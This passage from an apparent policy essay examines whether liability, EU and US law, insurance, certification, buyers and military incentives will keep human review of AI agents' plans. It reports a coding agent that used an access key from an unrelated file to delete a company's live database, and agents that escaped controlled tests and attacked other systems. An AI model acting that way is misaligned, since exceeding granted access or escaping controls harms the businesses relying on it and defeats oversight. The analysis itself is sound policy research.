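Full liability therefore keeps a firm checking only while checking loses it less than 2 million a year to rivals. Suppose two fully liable firms compete, and a firm that checks loses 3 million of profit to one that doesn't. Keeping the check then costs 5 million and saves 4 million, so both firms drop it. Neither gains customers from the other, and each ends up 2 million worse off than if both had kept checking. A court could prevent this by charging firms at least 1.25 times the loss. American courts can award such punitive damages, but usually only for outrageous conduct.

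The firm also acts on its own estimate of the risk. If it thinks the risk is a fifth of its true size, it expects to save 0.8 million by dropping the check, so it does, even if it would have to pay for all the harm.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court counts the check as reasonable care, a firm that keeps it spends 2 million and owes nothing, while a firm that drops it expects to pay 5 million. Keeping the check therefore saves the firm 3 million under negligence, compared with 2 million under strict liability. But if a judge would also accept a reviewer who clicks "approve" all day for 100,000 a year as reasonable care, hiring that reviewer is the firm's cheapest option. Under strict liability, the firm has no reason to hire such a reviewer,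 because doing so wouldn't prevent any losses.

### European law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to putting a checkability requirement into law. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under another article, firms using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

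This requires that someone be able to intervene, but people generally don't have to approve plans beforehand. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most such cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 is also not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing since updated, an amending law of May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so a firm that wanted to comply early would have had no official oversight standard to follow.

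Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks welcomed the postponement, which suggests that they expected the rules to be a burden. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much, but even she found the changes "more cosmetic than real". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she concludes that the EU mostly gave itself more time.

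The EU AI Act describes the human overseer's qualifications and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, therefore goes a little too far in complaining that nobody says who the overseer should be or how anyone will enforce the rule. But large fines deter only if they are likely. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million. The fine alone would justify spending €2 million a year on checking only if the firm saw more than a one-in-thirty chance each year of paying the full amount.

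The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will matter sooner, because member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another firm built the model, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and it cannot use a contract to escape liability to the victim. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), written for Austrian small businesses, explains that a faulty update can make the company liable, and so can a missing security update if the company still controls the software.

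Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament. Private parties generally cannot rely on a directive against each other until national law puts it into effect.

The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Someone injured by a defective agent can therefore recover the whole loss. The directive doesn't cover lost money, so it gives no compensation to someone whose savings an agent wastes. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October 2026 that they would bear such losses themselves if they gave an agent their login details.

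An American incident illustrates the commercial harm these limits would exclude. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent working for the company ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live customer database. Even in Europe, PocketOS could not have claimed compensation under the directive, because the data was professional and the victim was a company. It would have had to rely on its contract with the supplier or on ordinary negligence law.

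The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and later withdrew it. The directive would have let courts presume that a supplier's fault had caused the harm if the supplier had not designed its high-risk system for effective human oversight. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament now disagree about reviving such rules. Part of the link between oversight and liability will probably return anyway when Article 14 takes effect, because the product directive lets courts presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question.

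### American law

The United States has no general federal statute on who is legally responsible for harm caused by an AI agent. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question in June as wide open. AB 316, a California law passed in 2025, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It took effect in January 2026 and covers harms such as a wrong diagnosis or a defamatory text, according to the privacy organisation EPIC.

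AB 316 doesn't create strict liability. As CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) notes, defendants can still dispute what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. They can also argue that someone else, possibly the reviewer, was partly at fault.

Regulators and courts have mostly moved in the same direction. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, Brinsa reports. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue the supplier of screening software as an agent of the employers that used it. The ruling did not decide who was right. Around the end of September 2026, senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

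Companies that blame their chatbots have done badly elsewhere too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a wider trend of courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when a chatbot invents an answer that sounds like company policy.

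### Is a missing check negligence?

There is no leading case yet on whether failing to review an AI agent's plan is negligent. American judges often use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which a precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the expected harm it prevents.

B < P × L

In the example, B is 2 million and P × L is 4% of 100 million, or 4 million, so a firm without the check would be negligent. The court would consider the harm to everyone, not just the firm's share, and it need not accept profit lost to careless rivals as a reason to skip the check.

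Hand had also rejected the excuse that nobody else takes the precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By that reasoning, dropping human checks would not become reasonable just because every AI company did it. In practice, though, juries and expert witnesses give a lot of weight to what is normal in a trade, and it is hard to prove that a precaution nobody takes is reasonable.

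Courts have been clearest about lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI, but said that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected more than a thousand decisions worldwide about invented material in court papers. These rulings show that judges will punish people for not checking AI output when a professional rule requires a check and the judge can confirm the error in minutes. They also suggest that the punishment is too small or too unlikely to stop the practice.

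Negligence is harder to prove when an agent behaves in ways nobody predicted, because a company is usually negligent only if it could have foreseen the danger. But Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects jurors to see unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards, and advises companies to document their controls. This gives companies a reason to keep records, though they can document a review without taking it seriously.

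Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is the right framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk of harm to others. Under negligence, victims bear whatever risk is left after reasonable care. Strict liability would shift that risk to the company and discourage it from using an agent whose benefits don't outweigh the risk. Courts also wouldn't have to decide what a good check looks like, which seems a considerable advantage when even the companies don't know.

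### Blaming the reviewer

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system they barely controlled. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

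An employer generally has to pay for harm its employees cause through carelessness at work, so a company gains little in a civil case by blaming its own reviewer. It gains much more if the reviewer is a customer, a contractor or another firm.

In August 2025 a Miami jury found a Tesla driver 67% responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33% responsible. The driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot system and had dropped his phone. Total compensation came to about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. Without punitive damages, Tesla would have avoided two thirds of the loss because the driver had a duty to supervise. A company that could avoid that much would drop the check in the example above. But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million, almost twice the whole loss. Tesla said it would appeal.

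Courts don't always accept the defense that users should have checked an AI's output. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own business activity (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). If other courts agree, companies will not be able to save money by leaving the checking to users.

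The risk of blame, or even dismissal, doesn't guarantee that reviewers will pay attention. McClune cites a report that OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to grade AI answers, which people were supposed to grade.

### What insurers exclude, price and require

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to check. Suppose the firm in the example buys full cover at a price equal to its expected loss. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm checks, it has to charge everyone the same, and the check saves the firm nothing. If the insurer can tell, it charges 5 million without the check and 1 million with it, so the firm saves the full 4 million every year, long before any accident.

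Until recently, many firms had cover of the weakest kind. Ordinary policies didn't mention AI, so insurers paid for AI losses that they had never priced, an arrangement known as "silent AI". That is ending, according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each removes:

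| Form | Harm excluded if it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these forms. As described, the exclusions apply whether or not anyone checked the AI's work, so a careful firm loses the same cover as a careless one. Without that cover, a large firm has to pay for its own accidents, which gives it a strong reason to check. A firm with 30 million to lose still doesn't have enough reason, and its victims no longer have an insurer to claim from. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that most firms don't know they have lost cover, so many may not respond for now.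 His source, Erin Kenneally, runs a company that aims to sell underwriters the evidence for pricing AI risk, so she stands to benefit if the problem looks large.

Most cyber insurers, by contrast, are explaining how their existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Some are discussing two narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model causes losses at many companies at once. The other would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, a loss that a review of its plan might prevent. Cyber policies usually pay out only after a security event, and an agent's misuse of access its owner gave it may not count as one.

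Much of insurers' caution comes from the fear of many losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of six or more in a year is about one in 1,900. If all the clients use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected payment is unchanged, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla warn of such linked losses from shared models in a report summarised by Captive International. Human reviewers at each client would make failures less likely to coincide, unless they all trusted the model equally.

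Insurers also lack data. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). With so few claims, an insurer can't calculate how much a human check is worth. Still, the insurance broker Lockton has warned that pricing could change as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

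The newest insurers seem to prefer software to human reviewers. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in 2026, plans to monitor all of a client's agents, block harmful actions automatically and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This makes sense because insurers want to reduce claims as cheaply as possible, and an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's trial. Insurance can therefore make a firm safer without keeping a person in charge. Insurers would support human review mainly where people catch expensive mistakes that software misses.

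### Selling a check that buyers can't see

A customer who receives a report, a program or a diagnosis usually can't tell whether a competent person reviewed the plan behind it. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how buyers' inability to judge quality can drive good products out of a market.

Suppose buyers value unchecked work at $100 and checked work at $120, and checking costs $10. Buyers and sellers could both gain from checking. But if buyers can't tell the two apart and think half of sellers check, they will pay $110 for either. A seller who checks gets the same price as the rest and spends $10 more, so sellers stop checking and the price falls to $100. Promises don't help, because a seller who doesn't check can make the same promise at no cost.

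A certificate can solve the problem if careless sellers find it hard to get. Let t be the chance that a seller who checks passes the audit, and f the chance that one who doesn't check passes. If a certificate raises the price by v and checking costs c, it pays to check only when

v·t − c > v·f, which is the same as t − f > c/v

With c = $10 and v = $20, the pass rates must differ by at least 50 percentage points. An auditor who passes every careful seller and 70% of careless ones is not strict enough, because a careless seller then expects $14 from applying and a careful one only $10.

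The leading attempt to certify AI agents is AIUC-1, from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) (Fortune, 2025). It combines audits, certificates and insurance. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get an insurance policy based on the certificate, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks on its agents, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The assurance firm LRQA notes that UiPath and Intercom were also early users.

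Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls, a yearly audit and quarterly technical tests. Zeltser also finds weaknesses that could raise f. The seller decides which agent the certificate covers and chooses its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That gives AIUC some incentive to be strict, but the incentive is weak while claims are rare and the company needs customers.

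The certificate also relies on simulated attacks, which test how an agent behaves but give a buyer little evidence of whether anyone read its plans. An auditor could certify human checking by using the planted bad proposals that Apollo Research suggested.

Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The outside auditors that the White House accord requires could have a similar effect on AI companies, but only if the companies don't choose and pay the auditors themselves.

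### What buyers say and what they buy

People say they want explanations and human review, but they don't offer to pay much for them. In 2022 Pascal König and two colleagues published a survey experiment in which more than 1,000 Germans chose between imaginary AI assistants with different features and prices. Respondents valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small increase in price was enough to cancel the benefit. Real customers may pay even less, because a 2005 review of studies that compared hypothetical with real payments found that people typically stated values about 35% higher than what they paid.

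Evidence from choices with something at stake is mixed. Chiara Longoni and her colleagues offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do it, compared with about a quarter when a computer would. In another of their studies, people's reluctance faded when AI advised a doctor who made the final decision. That arrangement is close to a human check, so the finding suggests that some buyers care more about having a person in charge than about having a person do the work. But the assessment was free, so the sign-ups don't show how much anyone would pay.

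In a field experiment on 6,200 customers of a financial company in China, Xueming Luo and colleagues found that a chatbot sold as much as skilled staff when customers didn't know it was a machine. When the chatbot told them at the start, sales fell by almost 80%. Customers clearly cared whether they were dealing with a machine, but they couldn't act on that until they were told. The experiment dates from 2019, and people have since become far more used to AI.

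The best evidence that people will pay for human involvement comes from tax software. Intuit's TurboTax Live adds a human expert who answers questions, reviews the return or prepares it. It brought in about $2 billion in the year to July 2025, roughly two fifths of the company's consumer revenue. Customers have a reason to pay for this because they are personally liable for mistakes on their returns. Many are also buying convenience or advice, so the figure overstates what they would pay for review alone.

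Experiments suggest that customers will pay a little more for other qualities they can't see if a label reveals them. In a study of online shopping, participants who could see privacy ratings paid about 60 cents more on purchases of around $15 to buy from a shop that better protected their privacy. In 26 American supermarkets, a Fair Trade label raised coffee sales by almost 10%. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8%, but a 9% rise cut sales of the cheaper one by 30%. A premium of 4–8% could cover a single review of a plan that takes a day to carry out, but not the delay if an agent had to wait for a person at every step.

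Some large buyers go further and refuse unchecked agents. *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that at least five big American banks block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, and that the broker Charles Schwab stops Meta's Muse agent from moving money. The banks do this even though it makes their services less convenient for customers. But blocking outside agents may also protect their business from rivals, and it doesn't show that they check their own agents more carefully.

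### Anthropic's customers and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products. The dispute shows how customers respond when an AI company publicly loses business for keeping a limit.

Consumers seem to have rewarded Anthropic at first. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps at the end of February. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US removals of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% in a day after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. But the people who removed the app that day may still have been a small share of its users, and downloading a free app takes little commitment.

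Business customers had more to lose. Anthropic told a court in March that more than 100 of them had contacted it with concerns, and that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. It was asking the court to block those actions, so it had reason to stress the damage. In April it announced that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It also said the number of customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled to more than 1,000 in under two months.

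Anthropic's losses, if any, were therefore small compared with its growth, but that growth came mostly from demand for Claude's programming tools and would probably have happened anyway. Nobody has published figures that separate customers who came because of the dispute from those who came for the product. Customers who approved of the limit on military use of Claude were also supporting a principle, and they might not accept slower or more expensive work in return for human review.

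### Harm that nobody can bill for

Liability and customers give companies the strongest reason to keep checks when harm is frequent, easy to trace and small enough to insure. A shop whose AI agent gives customers wrong refunds hears about it within days, pays for most of the damage and can estimate how much money a reviewer would save. Its insurer soon has enough claims to set a premium.

The incentive to check weakens if firms pay for the harm only years later. If claims come five years after the lapse and a firm discounts future costs at 15% a year, the 4 million saving in the example is worth only 1.99 million today, slightly less than the check costs. Hidden security flaws often cause this kind of delay. The incentive also weakens if many people each lose a little. An agent that wrongly costs ten million people $20 each does $200 million of damage, but hardly any of them would sue alone.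 Class actions help only where the law allows them and someone notices the pattern.

Liability gives companies even less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe. Suppose that a check costs 2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a 100 billion loss from 0.05% to 0.01%. It prevents 40 million of expected harm a year, twenty times its cost. But a company worth 1 billion can't lose more than that, so the check saves it only 0.4 million a year, less than the check costs. The largest AI companies have far more to lose, but none could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and a bad enough disaster might leave no court to hear the claim.

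The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts collect some of this money in advance. If an AI system did a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, the company would pay extra damages for the larger risk it had taken. This would give companies a reason to check before a disaster. However, judges would have to estimate how close the accident had come to something far worse, and they could apply the rule only after an accident had injured somebody. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have escaped from controlled tests and attacked other companies' systems without causing any reported damage, according to Claims Journal. Weil's rule would need warnings like these, but people usually can't sue unless they have suffered a loss.

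Most of these pressures do not apply when an AI company uses its own models internally. No customer asks for a certificate, and the EU's product directive generally does not cover an unreleased model, because it is not yet on the market. The AI Act's oversight rules largely exempt research and testing before release. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses who should answer for harm during testing, a question that has become more urgent since the Commission withdrew its liability proposal. California's AB 316 does apply to internal use, but only once an injured person sues. A company that lets agents design its next model without review therefore saves time immediately, and may owe nothing until serious harm occurs outside the company.

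## Would militaries keep human checks when speed matters?

Liability and customers put little pressure on armed forces to keep human checks. Courts seldom make them pay for the harm they do in combat, and the people they harm are not their customers. Armed forces also have a reason to drop human approval that few companies share, because an enemy who decides faster may destroy them while they wait for it.

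### When does waiting lose?

Suppose two forces are searching for each other and whoever fires first usually wins. Both have AI systems that can find a target and aim a weapon. One force lets its system fire immediately, and the other requires a person to approve each shot first. The second force fires too late in most encounters, so eventually it must drop the requirement or accept defeat. This is the argument from speed, and it applies even if everyone agrees that human approval prevents mistakes.

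Its strength depends on how long the approval takes compared with everything else. Let both forces need the same average time, m, to find a target and aim, and let the actual times follow an exponential distribution, a standard model for random waits. If one force adds a wait of w for approval, the chance that it still fires first is

½ × e^(−w/m)

| Contest | Average time for everything else | Wait for approval | Chance of acting first |
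|---|---|---|---|
| Two armed drones meeting | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 7% |
| Artillery units hunting each other | 10 minutes | 20 seconds | 48% |
| Artillery units hunting each other | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 30% |
| Rival staffs planning an offensive | 4 days | 2 hours | 49% |

The times are only illustrations, but they show why the argument can't be applied to a whole military, because a 20-second check is disastrous for the drones but hardly matters for the artillery.

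Defence against missiles is the clearest case in its favour. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can see a missile skimming 5 metres above the waves from about

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km

A missile flying at 800 metres a second covers 28 kilometres in about 35 seconds. If the ship needs 10 seconds to track it and must fire at least 15 seconds before impact, a person has about 10 seconds to decide, and less for each missile if several arrive together. Navies have therefore used guns such as the American Phalanx for decades, which pick out and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves once the crew switches on automatic mode.

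Automatic missile defence can meet the checkability requirement because people still approve the strategy, though not each shot. The crew decides when to switch the gun on, knowing which aircraft are nearby and what the gun will shoot at. The strategy's likely effects are easy to judge because the gun follows a simple rule, covers a small area and shoots at machines.

The argument is much weaker for fixed targets, such as bridges and fuel depots, which will still be there after an hour's review. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, so a slow approval can let it escape, but a quick one often leaves enough time to strike.

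AI saves the most time in planning, where human checks also do the least harm. A US Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes (The Decoder, *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*). If an officer spent an hour checking the plan in each case, the total time would fall from 161 hours to 70 minutes, making the process about 138 times faster. Dropping the check would make it seven times faster again, but that helps only if an enemy could exploit the extra hour, and submarine patrols last for weeks. However, the check's share of the total time would rise from under 1% to 86%, making it the obvious step to cut.

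A stronger argument against checks in campaigns is that small delays add up. Under its new AI strategy, the Navy measures "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to a military response, on the theory that the force that learns fastest will dominate a long war. Suppose a force needs 23 hours to study the last day's fighting and change its tactics, and a check adds one more. It then adapts 60 times in two months instead of about 63. Missing three updates is a real disadvantage, but one bad lesson applied to a whole fleet could easily do more harm.

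### Why officers want to keep control

Commanders have their own reasons to want AI plans that people can check. Aircraft, artillery and ground troops share space, so each has to know roughly what the others will do. Even a clever manoeuvre can put a unit in the path of its own side's shells if nobody foresaw it.

Automatic weapons can kill their own side's forces, even in missile defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries had worked largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. That would have suited the heavy missile attacks the system was built for, but the batteries engaged only nine missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Over that many sorties,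 a system that mistook just one in 10,000 for a missile would threaten about four friendly aircraft.

A human check may not help if the person has too little time. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its captain approved the shot after a few minutes of confusion. Investigators found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

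Escalation is another reason to go slowly. In a wargame that the research organisation RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are old now, and a simulation puts nobody at risk, so the results are fairly weak evidence about current systems. But whichever model a military uses, a pause gives leaders time to find out whether the first shot was an accident.

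The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to call off attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and to take feasible precautions. Because precautions need only be feasible, a crew with ten seconds may be allowed to verify less than a staff with ten days. The law doesn't clearly require a person to approve each shot, but it holds commanders responsible for the attacks they order. A commander who can't explain why a system chose a target will find the attack hard to defend.

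These reasons protect some checks much better than others. Friendly fire immediately hurts the force that skipped the check. When a force wrongly kills foreign civilians, other people suffer most of the harm, and the consequences for the force, such as lost support or prosecutions, come late if they come at all. If armed forces respond to incentives as companies do, they will guard more carefully against friendly fire than against killing civilians by mistake.

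### What American policy requires

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) sets out its three categories:

| Type of weapon | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous (human in the loop) | Selects the targets or the specific group of targets |
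| Human-supervised (human on the loop) | Watches and can stop an attack |
| Autonomous (human out of the loop) | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets by itself |

The directive permits all three. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone must assess the surroundings, decide that the weapon is suitable for them and take responsibility for using it lawfully. The weapon can then operate on its own, without a person approving each strike, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

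Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this approval supervised systems that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, which are the cases where the argument for speed is strongest. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

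Approving the use of a weapon with a narrow range of behaviour is almost the same as approving its strategy. An officer who releases a missile that homes in on radar transmitters knows what it will try to do. But if an AI executor makes its own plan, the officer could approve its use without any idea what the plan will be. It is unclear whether that would count as an "appropriate" level of judgement, since the directive doesn't define the word.

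In January 2026 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War (2026), adopted an AI strategy built around speed. In the memorandum setting it out, Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote, without estimating either risk, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

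That sentence refers mainly to the speed of adopting AI, not of firing weapons. The memo doesn't remove human approval from strikes, and it left Directive 3000.09 in place. But it treats testing and certification as possible "blockers", and it sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. This weakens human judgement indirectly, because an officer can judge a system only if someone has learned how it behaves, and a new model every few months gives testers and officers less time to learn.

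Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but none of the measures he listed is an error rate. A program manager who reports deployment speed every month but never has to report mistakes has an obvious reason to shorten the checks. The Decoder reports that the Navy has since copied the sentence about imperfect alignment into its own strategy.

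President Trump's memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, June 2026) gives more weight to control. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it makes commanders accountable for using it lawfully. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. This means people watch the system during and after an action but don't have to approve the action beforehand. The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by early September and review it every year.

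Congress may define the standard more closely. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what a weapon would need:

- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor it
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that restores manual control
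- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- compliance with international law and the rules of engagement

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a record of failures and near misses, and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. These rules would make "appropriate" much less vague. The target records seem especially useful, because an investigator could use them to see whether the operator had anything to judge. But the rules too would not require approval before each strike, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two thirds.

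The committee draft is not binding until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, which had probably not happened by the end of November. The draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and on 30 November the officials setting up such a command were still planning for the possibility that Congress would not act.

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Its planners intend to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have a first working version by 1 October, as reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command of this kind needs a law, but if none passes, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

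The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons, and having so many puts a different kind of pressure on human checks. Suppose that each of 1,000 drones finds one possible target an hour. If each approval took 20 seconds, six operators could handle them all. If each took five minutes, the force would need about 83 operators working without a break. A commander could therefore prefer the shorter check even when no single decision is urgent.

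### How the Pentagon pressed Anthropic

A supplier can also write limits into its contract, and Anthropic tried to keep two. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for military users always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those terms and couldn't see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

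Dario Amodei explained the refusal in emails to the department, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he did not mean to second-guess how the military conducts operations. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". His reason for the limit will weaken as models become more reliable.

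The Pentagon's main objection was that a company should not decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, Congress and elected leaders set the limits on war, and a supplier's terms of service add restrictions that voters cannot remove. The January memo had already required every contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" language.

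Under Secretary Emil Michael added practical concerns in a March 2026 memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, that the model might get worse as the company changed it, and that the department could not see inside it to find out. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation.

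The phone call is the strongest of these practical points. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer, and somebody outside the chain of command may judge badly because they don't know the situation. The democratic argument is also reasonable, at least where the law sets clear limits. The sabotage argument is much weaker. Anthropic had no access to models it had delivered, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Amodei had also confirmed that the company had no objection to the operation in question. The department had worked under the same two limits without calling them a security risk. The day after it formally declared Anthropic a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

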